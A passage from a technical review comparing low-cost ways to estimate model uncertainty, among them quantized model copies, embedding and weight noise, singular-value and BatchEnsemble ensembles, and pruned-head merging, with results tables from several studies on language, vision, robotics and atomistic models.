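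### Two roundings of the same model

Nam and Lee made perturbed copies by rounding weights at random. Ordinary rounding can also produce a second ensemble member, and people who run a language model on their own computer often already have copies at more than one precision. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested whether disagreement between two such copies indicates a wrong answer.

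An 8-bit copy answers a multiple-choice question, and a copy with fewer bits reads the same question. The best score was one minus the probability that the rougher copy gives to the 8-bit copy's answer. If the 8-bit copy chooses C and the rougher copy gives C a probability of 0.3, the score is 0.7. Khan and T used Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters and 8,398 questions. They chose the precision and the score on half of the questions and reported results on the other half:

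| Score | Extra cost, in 8-bit passes | AUROC, 0.6B | AUROC, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit answer | 0 | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Disagreement with a 6-bit copy | 0.76 | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Confidence and 6-bit disagreement combined | 0.76 | 0.691 | 0.770 |
| Disagreement after reordering the options | 1.00 | 0.732 | 0.809 |

Khan and T simulated the rounding and didn't measure time, so overhead here means the amount of weight data the computer reads. Disagreement between the two copies was no better at finding errors than the entropy of the first copy's answer, which requires reading no extra weights. The two scores ranked the questions similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Combining them helped the smaller model a little, and the gain vanished when they shuffled the disagreement scores among questions of similar entropy from the same task. This suggests that the rougher copy adds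 some information about individual questions, but very little.

Asking the 8-bit copy again with the answer options reordered worked much better. This tests whether the model's choice depends on something irrelevant, without changing the weights. The resulting ranking correlated with entropy at only 0.47, so it added more new information.

More coarsely quantized copies made worse ensemble members. The smaller model's 6-bit copy changed 15.8% of the answers without losing accuracy. The 4-bit copy changed 50.6%, and accuracy fell from 49.5% to 36.8%. The 3-bit copy's accuracy was at chance. With that copy, one measure of disagreement had an AUROC of 0.41 for flagging errors, worse than chance, because random answers disagree most with confident answers, which are more often right. The mutual information among four 4-bit copies was no better than chance at flagging errors (AUROC 0.5).

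To test whether rounding works better than random noise, Khan and T added Gaussian noise to the weights with the same average size as the 4-bit rounding errors. The rounded copy had an AUROC of 0.55, while three noisy copies ranged from 0.53 to 0.65, so rounding had no visible advantage. Both kinds of copy became less informative as they changed more answers. The test put Gaussian noise at a disadvantage, though, because 4-bit rounding errors are about four times as large as 6-bit errors, and the study has no noisy copies at the 6-bit level, where rounding worked best.

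The extra pass looks even less worthwhile if a larger model is available. Sending the 0.6-billion-parameter model's most uncertain 20% of questions to the 1.7-billion-parameter model gives an overall accuracy of 54.7% if they are chosen by disagreement and 53.9% if they are chosen by entropy. But entropy doesn't need the extra pass, so with the same total compute it can be used to send 44% of the questions, which raises accuracy to 59.3%.

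Khan and T found that one mild perturbation gives a usable warning signal on small models, though it is hardly better than a signal that needs no extra computation. They didn't compare their perturbed copies with independently trained models, so their results don't show how closely the signal follows a trained ensemble. They also didn't complete a test of repeated sampling.

### Noise in the input embeddings

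A low token probability doesn't always mean that the reasoning is uncertain. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model tracks football players as they swap positions. The model gave the first word of its last sentence, "At", a probability of only 0.25, but "After" and "Now" would have led to the same conclusion. Its mistake came earlier, when it wrote that Claire was now "left" midfielder instead of "right", and it had given "left" a probability of 0.77.

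Wen and colleagues add a little random noise to the embedding of every token in the question and response, and measure how much each token's log-probability varies over 20 repetitions. In their example, a small disturbance lowered the probability of "At" only from 0.252 to 0.248, but lowered that of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696. A second version replaces the random noise with one step in the direction that most reduces the probability of the whole response.

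Wen and colleagues' method changes the input and leaves the model fixed, so it measures how firmly the preceding text supports each token. It shifts each occurrence of a word independently, whereas noise on the model's embedding table would shift every occurrence in the same way.

The study compared its scores with TokUR, token probability and repeated sampling on the same responses. For each model, it used 300 faulty solutions in mathematics and 300 in logic. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong step in each solution, and human reviewers agreed with 94% of the 180 labels they checked. The table shows how often that step was among the 10% of steps that each score ranked as most uncertain. Flagging 10% of steps at random would catch roughly 10% of these first errors.

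| Score | Llama, maths | Qwen, maths | Mistral, maths | Llama, logic | Qwen, logic | Mistral, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 19% | 21% | 16% | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Repeated sampling | 21% | 20% | 15% | 23% | 31% | 16% |
| TokUR | 27% | 26% | 28% | 27% | 29% | 25% |
| Random embedding noise | 40% | 33% | 31% | 33% | 38% | 28% |
| Directed embedding noise | 45% | 35% | 34% | 42% | 40% | 35% |

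These results support weight noise more strongly than TokUR's own experiments do. All the scores compare steps within one response, so response length can't explain why TokUR beat token probability. But embedding noise beat both, and it is easier to apply. Wen and colleagues left TokUR out of a further test on newer models because adapting its weight noise to those models would have taken substantial extra work.

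Embedding noise also added little to the running time. Llama averaged 12.8 seconds to write a response. Scoring it afterwards took 0.9 seconds with 20 random disturbances and 0.28 seconds with the directed one, because a model can process a finished text much faster than it can write one. The directed version needed about 3 gigabytes of extra memory. Weight noise need not add much computation either, since a noisy copy of the weights can also score a finished text in a single pass, as long as the copies don't write their own responses. None of the three studies of generated answers, including this one, compares its scores with those of a trained ensemble.

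### Made-up facts

Perturbation does worse when a language model invents a fact. Zhang and colleagues used FactScore, a test that breaks generated text into single claims and checks each one. Across all responses, 52.4% of their model's claims were true. The figure was 61.5% in the half of responses with the lowest mean member entropy, but only 45.3% in the half with the lowest mutual information, where the noisy copies agreed most.

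Wen and colleagues had similar trouble when models wrote biographies of celebrities. Embedding noise reached an AUROC of at most 0.68 for detecting false claims, while a method that checks each claim against several other sampled responses reached 0.78 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. They suggest that invented facts often have little basis in the preceding text, so perturbing that text does little to expose them. Repeated sampling works because a model inventing a birthplace may name a different town each time.

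Sampling also did best in a broader comparison, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 uncertainty methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming. The two scores with the best overall performance both measure agreement between sampled answers. One of them, the degree score, did poorly in TokUR's experiments. Zhang and colleagues note that its designers meant it for short answers, and two long solutions can be hard to compare even when they reach the same number. Their baselines don't include a simple self-consistency check on the final answers.

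Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, also use noise to look for invented facts, and Lee and Har list their work among earlier methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty by perturbation. Besides weights and embeddings, one can add noise to a model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. For a single token, activation noise can imitate weight noise exactly. If E is a matrix of independent random numbers with standard deviation σ, and h is the list of activations that enters the layer, then

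$$(W+E)h = Wh + Eh, \qquad Eh \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\ \sigma^2\|h\|^2 I\big)$$

For a single token, adding random numbers of size σ‖h‖ to the layer's output therefore has the same effect as changing its weights. Over a whole text, the effects differ. A copy with altered weights uses the same perturbation E throughout, so it shifts two tokens with similar activations in the same direction, whereas fresh activation noise shifts them independently. Weight noise therefore simulates a model that has learned something slightly different and applies it consistently, while activation noise simulates one that computes unreliably. Activation noise of fixed size also disturbs strong and weak activations equally, but weight noise disturbs strong ones more.

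### Warning that a robot will fail

A vision-language-action model takes camera images, the robot's current position and a written instruction, and outputs movements. Many such models give no probabilities for their movements, so their entropy can't be calculated. One of them, π0.5, starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into a plan of several movements. Running it again with different random numbers gives another plan, but the differences between plans mostly reflect how many ways the model can do the task. Lee and Har wanted to measure how much the plan depends on the exact weights.

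They perturb one matrix in each layer of the part that interprets the images and the instruction, except in the first layer. The noise has low rank:

$$\Delta W = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\,AB^\top$$

A and B are matrices of standard normal numbers with r = 64 columns each, and d_in is the number of inputs to the layer. The noise shifts each of the layer's outputs by a random amount with standard deviation σ√r times the typical size of the layer's inputs, so keeping the noise at the same level with a different rank r requires a different σ. Each copy keeps the same noise for the whole attempt at a task, unlike in TokUR.

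The ensemble consists of the original model and four noisy copies, all given the same starting random numbers. At each step of a plan, Lee and Har compute the variance across the five models in each of the seven quantities that control the arm and gripper. They average these variances over the whole plan to get its score, then average the scores of the last five plans to smooth out brief jumps. The robot always carries out the original model's plan.

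An alarm also needs a threshold. Lee and Har took 50 successful attempts under normal conditions, recorded the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the second-highest of these 50 scores. If new attempts resemble these, at most 5% of the successful ones will trigger a false alarm. People most need the alarm when conditions change, but this guarantee no longer holds then.

The main test covered 6,000 simulated attempts in which the position or appearance of objects, or their surroundings, had changed. Two of the baselines measure how unfamiliar the model's internal features are. One uses their distance to clusters of familiar features. The other, random network distillation, trains a small network on familiar features and measures its error on new ones. The remaining two baselines run the unchanged model with different random numbers. Sampling variance scores the resulting plans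 the same way as the noisy copies' plans, while action entropy measures how widely the planned positions of the robot's hand spread. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged.

| Method | AUROC, simulation | Balanced accuracy, simulation | AUROC, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to familiar clusters | 0.625 | 0.568 | 0.822 |
| Random network distillation | 0.736 | 0.630 | 0.948 |
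| Action entropy | 0.843 | 0.706 | 0.716 |
| Sampling variance | 0.814 | 0.712 | 0.803 |
| Weight noise | 0.866 | 0.760 | 0.862 |

Weight noise had a higher AUROC than sampling variance in all 12 groups of simulated tasks. Since the two methods differ only in what they vary, this is good evidence that changing the weights gives information about errors that resampling the movements doesn't. Weight noise also had a higher average AUROC than action entropy, but that lead is less certain. Each method was ahead in six groups, and most of the difference in their averages comes from one group, in which weight noise had an AUROC of 0.640 and action entropy 0.428. Without that group, the averages would be 0.886 and 0.880. The study didn't test the entropy measure on the plans of the noisy copies, which might have combined the advantages of both methods.

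When weight noise detected a failure, it did so on average 56% of the way through the attempt, compared with 49% for sampling variance. In one simulated failure, the robot picked up a bowl correctly but put it down where the plate had stood during training. The score crossed the threshold before the robot failed.

In the real-robot test, Lee and Har trained the model to put a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black cup. The robot failed in 20 of 50 attempts, and random network distillation flagged failures best. They suggest that unfamiliar features are a better guide to failure when the robot has only one task. They computed all the scores afterwards from recorded inputs, so they did not test whether the alarm could stop a moving robot.

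Although the method needs no training, choosing the noise scale σ required examples of failure. For π0.5, the best value was 0.6 in simulation but 0.1 on the real robot, where it was chosen using 20 successes and 10 failures. On the real robot, AUROC had already dropped to 0.40 at σ = 0.3, so the simulator's setting would probably have performed worse than chance there. For OpenVLA-OFT, the best value was 0.05. This model always gives the same plan for the same input, so weight noise can produce disagreement where resampling can't.

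Lee and Har didn't measure how much delay the extra copies cause. Five models need five forward passes per plan, though each plan covers about ten movements. Sampling can reuse one analysis of the images and the instruction, because only the starting random numbers change. Weight noise alters the part of the model that does this analysis, so every copy has to repeat it. Fewer copies would be enough, since comparing the original model with a single noisy copy gave an average AUROC of 0.852 in simulation, close to the 0.866 from all five models.

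Weight noise helped predict failures, but the experiments don't show whether it does so as well as a trained ensemble, because they didn't include one. The comparison is feasible. According to Lee and Har, Römer and colleagues fine-tuned several vision-language-action models separately in 2026 and measured how much their flow velocities differed. Such models use these velocities to turn random numbers into a plan.

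## Does a little training make a better substitute than random noise?

Random noise usually makes each copy of a model slightly worse, while another training run can find different weights that work equally well. Several methods try to get this benefit with a fraction of the resources by sharing most of the pretrained weights and training a small part separately for each member. On image classification, such ensembles have matched the likelihood of ensembles made by fine-tuning one pretrained model several times, but not that of ensembles of networks trained separately from the start.

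### Training only the singular values

Any weight matrix W is the product of three simpler matrices:

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

The columns of V are input directions at right angles to one another, and the columns of U are output directions. Σ is diagonal and holds the singular values σ_i, each of which says how strongly the matrix passes input direction v_i on to output direction u_i. (These σ_i are unrelated to the noise scale σ.)

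Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, treat U and V as knowledge from pretraining and freeze them. Each member m trains its own singular values, which start close to the pretrained ones:

$$W^{(m)} = U\,\Sigma^{(m)} V^\top, \qquad \Sigma^{(m)}_{\text{start}} = \Sigma\odot(1+\varepsilon^{(m)}), \quad \varepsilon^{(m)}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{\text{init}}^2 I)$$

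The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. With σ_init = 0.01, each singular value starts about 1% away from its pretrained value. Each member also trains its own biases and a final classification layer. All members process the same batches and minimise their average loss, but they share no trainable weights, so this is nearly the same as training each one separately.

Suppose a matrix has singular values of 3 and 1, so it maps the input v₁ + v₂ to 3u₁ + u₂. One member might learn singular values of 3.3 and 0.7, which map the same input to 3.3u₁ + 0.7u₂. Members can scale each direction differently, but none can map v₁ to u₂. If pretraining paired the wrong directions in this matrix, every member keeps that pairing. Turkoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their ensemble can inherit the pretrained model's biases and spurious correlations.

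### Other parts to train

A LoRA ensemble gives each member its own low-rank adapter on the frozen weights. An adapter can connect directions that the pretrained matrix didn't, but it needs more parameters.

BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba introduced in 2020, gives each member two vectors per layer. One rescales the layer's inputs and the other its outputs:

$$W_i = W\odot r_i s_i^\top = \mathrm{diag}(r_i)\,W\,\mathrm{diag}(s_i)$$

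The shared matrix W also trains, so the members influence one another through it.

For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each member needs this many numbers of its own, leaving out biases:

| Ensemble | Numbers per member | Share of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 16,777,216 | 100% |
| LoRA adapters of rank 8 | 65,536 | 0.4% |
| BatchEnsemble | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| Singular values | 4,096 | 0.02% |

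These savings apply to storage. On a conference poster for their paper, Turkoglu and colleagues claim "700× smaller memory" than a trained ensemble, but this figure compares only the memory added to that of a single model. Eight separate BERT models need 700% more memory than one, while eight sets of singular values need 1% more, so the total memory differs by about eight times. This saving is hard to achieve while the model runs. For a square matrix, U and V are each as large as W. Turkoglu and colleagues' software also runs all the members in parallel, which they say prevents the full memory saving.

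The method also does not reduce the number of operations per prediction, because each member still needs a forward pass. With eight members on BERT, processing one short text took 21.9 milliseconds, compared with about 25 for eight separate models run one after another.

Hydra Ensembles reduce the running time compared with separate models. In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads for Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2026) start with a transformer that has 12 attention heads in each layer. These are units that select what information to combine from different parts of the input. They make three copies of the transformer, remove different heads from each, and usually fine-tune the copies separately. They then merge the copies into one network, keeping each copy's remaining heads side by side but averaging the weights of the feed-forward layers. In a test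 at reduced numerical precision, the merged network took 1.07 times as long to run as a single model, while three separate models took almost three times as long.

### Small trained parts against dropout

None of the main comparisons includes PEP's approach of adding small random noise to every weight. Their random baseline is Monte Carlo dropout, which disturbs the weights much more. At a dropout rate of 5%, its noise has a standard deviation of about 23% of each weight's size.

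The table shows negative log-likelihood. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) reports the CIFAR-10 results, and the developers of Singular Value Ensembles (SVE) and Hydra report the others. DINO and ViT-B/16 are pretrained image transformers, and SST-2 is a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

| Task and model | Single model | Dropout | Small trained part | Full ensemble | Members of the full ensemble |
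|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.237 | 0.210 | 0.230 (BatchEnsemble) | 0.152 | 4 networks trained from scratch |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.545 | 2.054 | 2.357 (BatchEnsemble) | 1.682 | 4 networks trained from scratch |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.74 (Hydra) | 0.65 | 3 networks pretrained and fine-tuned separately |
| CIFAR-100, DINO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.47 (SVE) | 0.50 | 4 fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network |
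| SST-2, BERT | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.21 (SVE) | 0.23 | 8 fine-tuned copies of one BERT |
| SST-2, BERT | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.24 (Hydra) | 0.24 | 3 classifiers on one shared BERT |

The small trained part matched or beat the full ensemble in the last three rows, where the ensemble's members also shared their pretraining. It fell well short in the first three, where the members shared only their design and data. All of these papers usually call the reference a "deep ensemble", so a claim to match one can mean different things depending on whether its members shared pretraining.

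Dropout beat BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10, although BatchEnsemble trains its perturbations. Zamyatin and colleagues report that they trained the network normally and turned dropout on only for testing, so it randomly perturbed a finished model. Dropout closed 32% of the likelihood gap to the trained ensemble, compared with 8% for BatchEnsemble.

Dropout made the likelihood worse in all four rows for the pretrained transformers, but this is weaker evidence against random noise than it seems. In another of Turkoglu and colleagues' tests, models had only about 200 training steps to learn 37 breeds of pet. The dropout model identified 26% of the photos correctly, compared with 81% for an ordinary model. Its accuracy also varied widely between runs, which suggests it had failed to train properly. A fairer test would add a small amount of noise after training.

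### How much the separate members contribute

SVE changes two things at once: it uses several members, and it fine-tunes only the singular values. Turkoglu and colleagues also tested a single model fine-tuned in this way, which helps to separate the two effects. The ensembles had four members each:

| Method | Accuracy, flowers | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, textures | Accuracy, pets | ECE, flowers | ECE, CIFAR-100 | ECE, textures | ECE, pets |
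|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, all weights fine-tuned | 86.3% | 82.1% | 60.2% | 81.4% | 3.9% | 6.2% | 11.6% | 8.6% |
| Single model, singular values only | 91.8% | 82.6% | 78.4% | 87.2% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 8.2% | 1.9% |
| Ensemble, all weights fine-tuned | 91.5% | 85.4% | 65.4% | 89.2% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 7.6% | 13.3% |
| LoRA ensemble | 94.6% | 88.2% | 78.4% | 86.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 6.6% | 9.0% |
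| SVE | 95.4% | 85.6% | 79.5% | 90.1% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 2.2% |

On the texture photos, SVE was 14 percentage points more accurate than the fully fine-tuned ensemble, but a single model with trained singular values already beat that ensemble by 13 points. Full fine-tuning seems to have worked badly on this dataset, which has only 1,880 training images. The single model also had a lower ECE than SVE on CIFAR-100 and pets. Ensembling clearly improved accuracy, particularly on flowers, but much of SVE's lead over the full ensemble comes from how it fine-tunes.

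In a further experiment on the flowers, members with no starting noise stayed identical during training, so their mutual information was 0, and accuracy was 90.8%. Starting noise of either 0.1% or 1% raised accuracy to almost 95% and gave the same mutual information, 0.039. Training, rather than the size of the initial noise, therefore produced most of the disagreement. At 10% noise, mutual information rose to 0.106 but accuracy fell to 76.3%, so training couldn't recover the accuracy lost to too much noise.

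The method also needs a well-pretrained model. On CIFAR-100, SVE did worse than the other methods when the network started from random weights, because the frozen directions contained no useful knowledge. With DINOv2, the most extensively pretrained of the three networks tested, it did best.

Turkoglu and colleagues tested how the CIFAR-100 models respond to unfamiliar images by giving them photos from CIFAR-10. When they used the confidence of the averaged prediction to tell these photos from CIFAR-100 images, AUROC was 0.766 for a single model, 0.750 for dropout, 0.792 for the fine-tuned ensemble, 0.816 for SVE and 0.828 for the LoRA ensemble.

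They also measured the disagreement itself, in a single run:

| | SVE | Fine-tuned ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, familiar images | 0.007 | 0.110 |
| Mutual information, unfamiliar images | 0.026 | 0.354 |
| AUROC from mutual information | 0.827 | 0.825 |
| AUROC from total entropy | 0.839 | 0.819 |

SVE's members disagreed only about a fifteenth as much as the fine-tuned ensemble's, but their disagreement separated familiar from unfamiliar images equally well. SVE can therefore replace the fine-tuned ensemble for telling these two groups of images apart, but not for estimating how much the fine-tuned members would disagree. The paper doesn't report a correlation between the two methods' scores, so they might still rank individual images differently.

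Disagreement was less useful than confidence for finding wrong answers. Discarding the 30% of CIFAR-100 images with the most disagreement, measured by mutual information, left SVE with 95.1% accuracy on the rest and the fine-tuned ensemble with 95.4%. Discarding the least confident 30% instead raised these figures to 96.9% and 97.1%.

### Learning the size of the noise

Training can also shape the noise around one model instead of producing separate ensemble members. Laplace-LoRA (Yang et al., 2024) fine-tunes one adapter and then applies the Laplace approximation to its weights, so the noise depends on the fine-tuning data.

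BLoB, which Wang and colleagues published the same year, learns the noise during fine-tuning. In methods of this kind, each perturbed weight has a trainable mean μ and a trainable standard deviation s. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\text{loss}(\mu+s\odot\varepsilon)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu,s^2)\,\|\,\text{prior}\big)$$

The first term shrinks the noise on weights where noise does harm. The second term penalizes moving away from a chosen prior distribution, which keeps the noise from disappearing.

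Turkoglu and colleagues compared these methods on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with Llama-2-7B:

| Method | Members or samples | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1 | 84.7% | 13.4% | 1.26 |
| Dropout | 10 | 85.0% | 12.4% | 1.11 |
| Ensemble of fine-tuned models | 3 | 85.8% | 9.9% | 0.83 |
| LoRA ensemble | 5 | 86.0% | 9.0% | 0.92 |
| Laplace-LoRA | Not given | 85.1% | 5.4% | 0.49 |
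| BLoB | 10 | 85.5% | 3.6% | 0.40 |
| SVE | 4 | 84.9% | 5.8% | 0.47 |
| SVE | 16 | 85.8% | 3.8% | 0.43 |

All members of the full ensemble started from the published Llama weights. Turkoglu and colleagues credit the dropout, ensemble, Laplace-LoRA and BLoB results to earlier papers, so small differences between rows mean little. But the learned noise had about half the negative log-likelihood of the three fine-tuned models, even though it perturbs a single adapter. When Laplace-LoRA perturbed only the last layer, its ECE was 11.6%, so most of its benefit came from noise in earlier layers.

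Learned noise can be slow to use. In the timing test on BERT, Laplace-LoRA took 313 milliseconds per text, 14 times as long as SVE. Learned noise may also be unnecessary for calibration, since Training-Free Bayesianization, which doesn't train its noise, had a lower ECE than an adapter ensemble in every test by Shi and colleagues.

### Do BatchEnsemble's members differ?

BatchEnsemble closed so little of the gap on CIFAR-10 because its members hardly disagreed. Zamyatin and colleagues computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the four members' predictions, which by their definition equals the mutual information:

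| Test images | Dropout | BatchEnsemble | Trained ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.088 | 0.008 | 0.176 |
| House numbers | 0.122 | 0.010 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble detected the unfamiliar images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.888, compared with 0.893 for a single network, 0.884 for dropout and 0.924 for the trained ensemble. Dropout produced 12 times as much disagreement as BatchEnsemble but did not detect these images any better, although the AUROC was calculated from the confidence of the averaged prediction, not the disagreement.

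The researchers then compared the members directly in a small network for handwritten digits. They counted how often two members predicted different digits and measured the cosine similarity of their weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. BatchEnsemble's members almost always predicted the same digit, even for pictures of clothing, and their weights had a similarity of about 1. Separately trained networks often predicted different digits and had dissimilar weights.

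Training seems to have made the members more alike. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the scaling vectors from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, which should give two members a similarity of about 0.64 before training.

Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight settings available to separate networks. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same is true of LoRA ensembles and SVE, which produced useful disagreement in other tests.

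BatchEnsemble saved little training time either. The researchers repeated each example four times per batch so that every member was trained on all the data. Training took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for the trained ensemble and 15 for a single network.

Their networks were smaller and trained for less time than those in the original BatchEnsemble study, which reported better results. But Gabetni and colleagues also found little benefit with a larger transformer on ImageNet, where BatchEnsemble classified 80.5% of images correctly, compared with 80.7% for a single model.

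Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) report in a reply, *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, that the method works on other kinds of data. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 units on tables of census, medical and housing data, and a recurrent version on electricity and temperature records. Each ensemble had ten members, which in the full ensemble were separate networks trained from scratch. BatchEnsemble matched or nearly matched the full ensemble on most measures, including how well its uncertainty estimates ranked the errors.

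One test left unusual homes out of the California housing training data and put them in the test set. The typical error rose to about 0.18 for both BatchEnsemble and the full ensemble, compared with 0.54 for dropout. The variance between BatchEnsemble's members rose from 0.001 to 0.073, which shows that they can disagree. The full ensemble's rose to 0.386. An error of 0.18 corresponds to a variance of about 0.03, so both methods predicted too much variance, but BatchEnsemble's total of 0.111 was closer than the full ensemble's 0.417.

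Blørstad and colleagues suggest that BatchEnsemble's members don't diverge in image networks because these networks reuse the same small filters across the whole image. They admit that this doesn't explain the failure on handwritten digits, where the network had no such filters. Anyone using BatchEnsemble with a foundation model would need to check the members' disagreement before relying on it.

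### Pruned heads against separate pretraining

Gabetni and colleagues' image experiments offer the most demanding comparison for a pretrained model, since their full ensemble repeated the pretraining. AUROC here measures how well each method detects unfamiliar images, averaged over several datasets:

| Method | Accuracy, ImageNet | NLL, ImageNet | AUROC, ImageNet | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | NLL, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
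|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 80.7% | 0.71 | 0.844 | 92.2% | 0.25 | 0.855 |
| Dropout | 80.3% | 0.73 | 0.837 | 92.0% | 0.25 | 0.847 |
| LoRA ensemble | 80.7% | 0.71 | 0.842 | 92.1% | 0.26 | 0.858 |
| One pruned model | 80.2% | 0.77 | 0.857 | 91.7% | 0.30 | 0.898 |
| Hydra | 80.9% | 0.74 | 0.863 | 92.1% | 0.28 | 0.894 |
| Separately pretrained ensemble | 82.2% | 0.65 | 0.855 | 93.5% | 0.22 | 0.861 |

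The separately pretrained ensemble had clearly better accuracy and likelihood than Hydra. Hydra detected unfamiliar images better than the ensemble, but so did a single pruned model, which has no ensemble members whose predictions could differ. On CIFAR-100, the pruned model also detected them better than Hydra. Most of the gain in detection therefore comes from choosing which heads to remove. This version of Hydra needs validation data with noisy or unusual inputs for this choice, and the developers chose the single pruned model's heads partly by how well they detected out-of-distribution inputs.

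The LoRA ensemble did no better than a single model here, but in Turkoglu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test it was six percentage points more accurate. Their single model was weaker than the one here and had all its weights fine-tuned, so part of that gain may again come from a better way of fine-tuning.

Hydra can also work with no training after pruning. Gabetni and colleagues removed heads from CLIP and merged three pruned versions directly. Averaged over nine datasets, ECE fell from 8.7% to 3.5%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 73.7% to 74.0%. Temperature scaling reduced ECE to 4.0%. Choosing the heads carefully was essential, because a standard pruning method that removed two of the 12 heads per layer cut a single model's accuracy to 60.8%. Gabetni and colleagues did not compare these results with a full ensemble.

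### Ten decoders for image segmentation

A segmentation model labels every pixel in an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian. Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) tested uncertainty methods on SAM2, Meta's segmentation model, in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*. *Towards Integrating Uncertainty for Domain-Agnostic Segmentation* (2025) had already applied four uncertainty strategies to SAM models, including Laplace noise on the last layer, although Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich describe their evaluation as the first of its kind.

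Landgraf and colleagues used an ensemble of ten separately initialised decoders that share SAM2's encoder. The encoder turns an image into features, and the decoders turn the features into labels. Each batch trains only one decoder, so each decoder is trained on about a tenth of the batches. For dropout, they ran one model ten times with a dropout rate of 20%. Test-time augmentation averages predictions for flipped and rescaled versions of the image.

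These are the results for street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures how well predicted regions overlap the true ones. A pixel counts as flagged if its entropy is above the image's median, so random scores would flag about half of the wrong pixels:

| Method | mIoU | ECE | Wrong pixels flagged | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decoder | 76.6% | 0.95% | 76.2% | 59 ms |
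| Dropout | 76.1% | 1.30% | 80.2% | 656 ms |
| Test-time augmentation | 76.8% | 1.76% | 81.3% | 203 ms |
| Ten decoders | 74.4% | 0.65% | 91.7% | 315 ms |

Ten trained decoders flagged errors much better than dropout. They also took half the time, because the encoder ran only once. In artificial fog, they flagged 89.5% of wrong pixels, compared with 81.4% for dropout. But their segmentation was less accurate than the single decoder's in all four test settings. On indoor scenes, they flagged slightly fewer errors than the single decoder (80.0% compared with 81.3%), though all the methods segmented these scenes poorly.

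Landgraf and colleagues didn't train a full ensemble. They also scored pixels by total entropy, so the results don't show how much the decoders' disagreement contributed. Saving snapshots from a single run would require even less training than ten decoders. *ST-LoRA* (2026) does this for farm images. It fine-tunes adapters over five cycles, lowering the learning rate during each cycle and saving the weights at the end.

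### Several output layers for atomic forces

Chemists use neural networks to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. If the network gets the forces wrong, a simulation can drift into arrangements that real atoms would never form, so it is useful to have a warning when an arrangement is unlike those in the training data.

*Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* (2025) adds several output layers to MACE, a foundation model for atoms. Shared layers describe each atom's surroundings, and each output layer, or head, converts that description into an energy E_n. The force on an atom is the rate at which the energy falls as the atom moves:

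$$F_{i,n} = -\frac{\partial E_n}{\partial r_i}$$

Here r_i is the position of atom i. The uncertainty for an atom is the standard deviation of the heads' forces, averaged over the three spatial directions. Two heads whose energies always differ by the same amount predict identical forces, so they count as agreeing. This is sensible because a constant shift in energy doesn't affect how atoms move.

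The heads can train on separate or overlapping parts of the data. Because each head learns from a different set of examples, the heads differ in a way that random noise can't reproduce. But like noise in the last layer alone, they can fail to detect an unfamiliar arrangement if the shared layers represent it like a familiar one.

Repeating more of the training can expose some of those mistakes. *Uncertainty quantification design principles for machine learning interatomic potentials* compares two kinds of MACE committee on clusters of argon atoms. In one, the models are trained with different random seeds. In the other, four different pretrained versions of MACE are each fine-tuned on the same data. The second kind also varies the pretrained description of the atoms, so its disagreement can reflect pretraining choices that models differing only in their output layers would share.

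*Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (2023) compared an ensemble of separately trained networks with three methods that need only one network. None of the three methods, which did not include random weight noise, consistently outperformed the ensemble.

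## Does disagreement in a full ensemble itself track reliability?

In 2026 Turkoglu and colleagues advertised their singular value method as "Deep Ensemble quality". How much such a claim means depends on how well disagreement in a trained ensemble predicts errors.

### Calibration on distorted inputs

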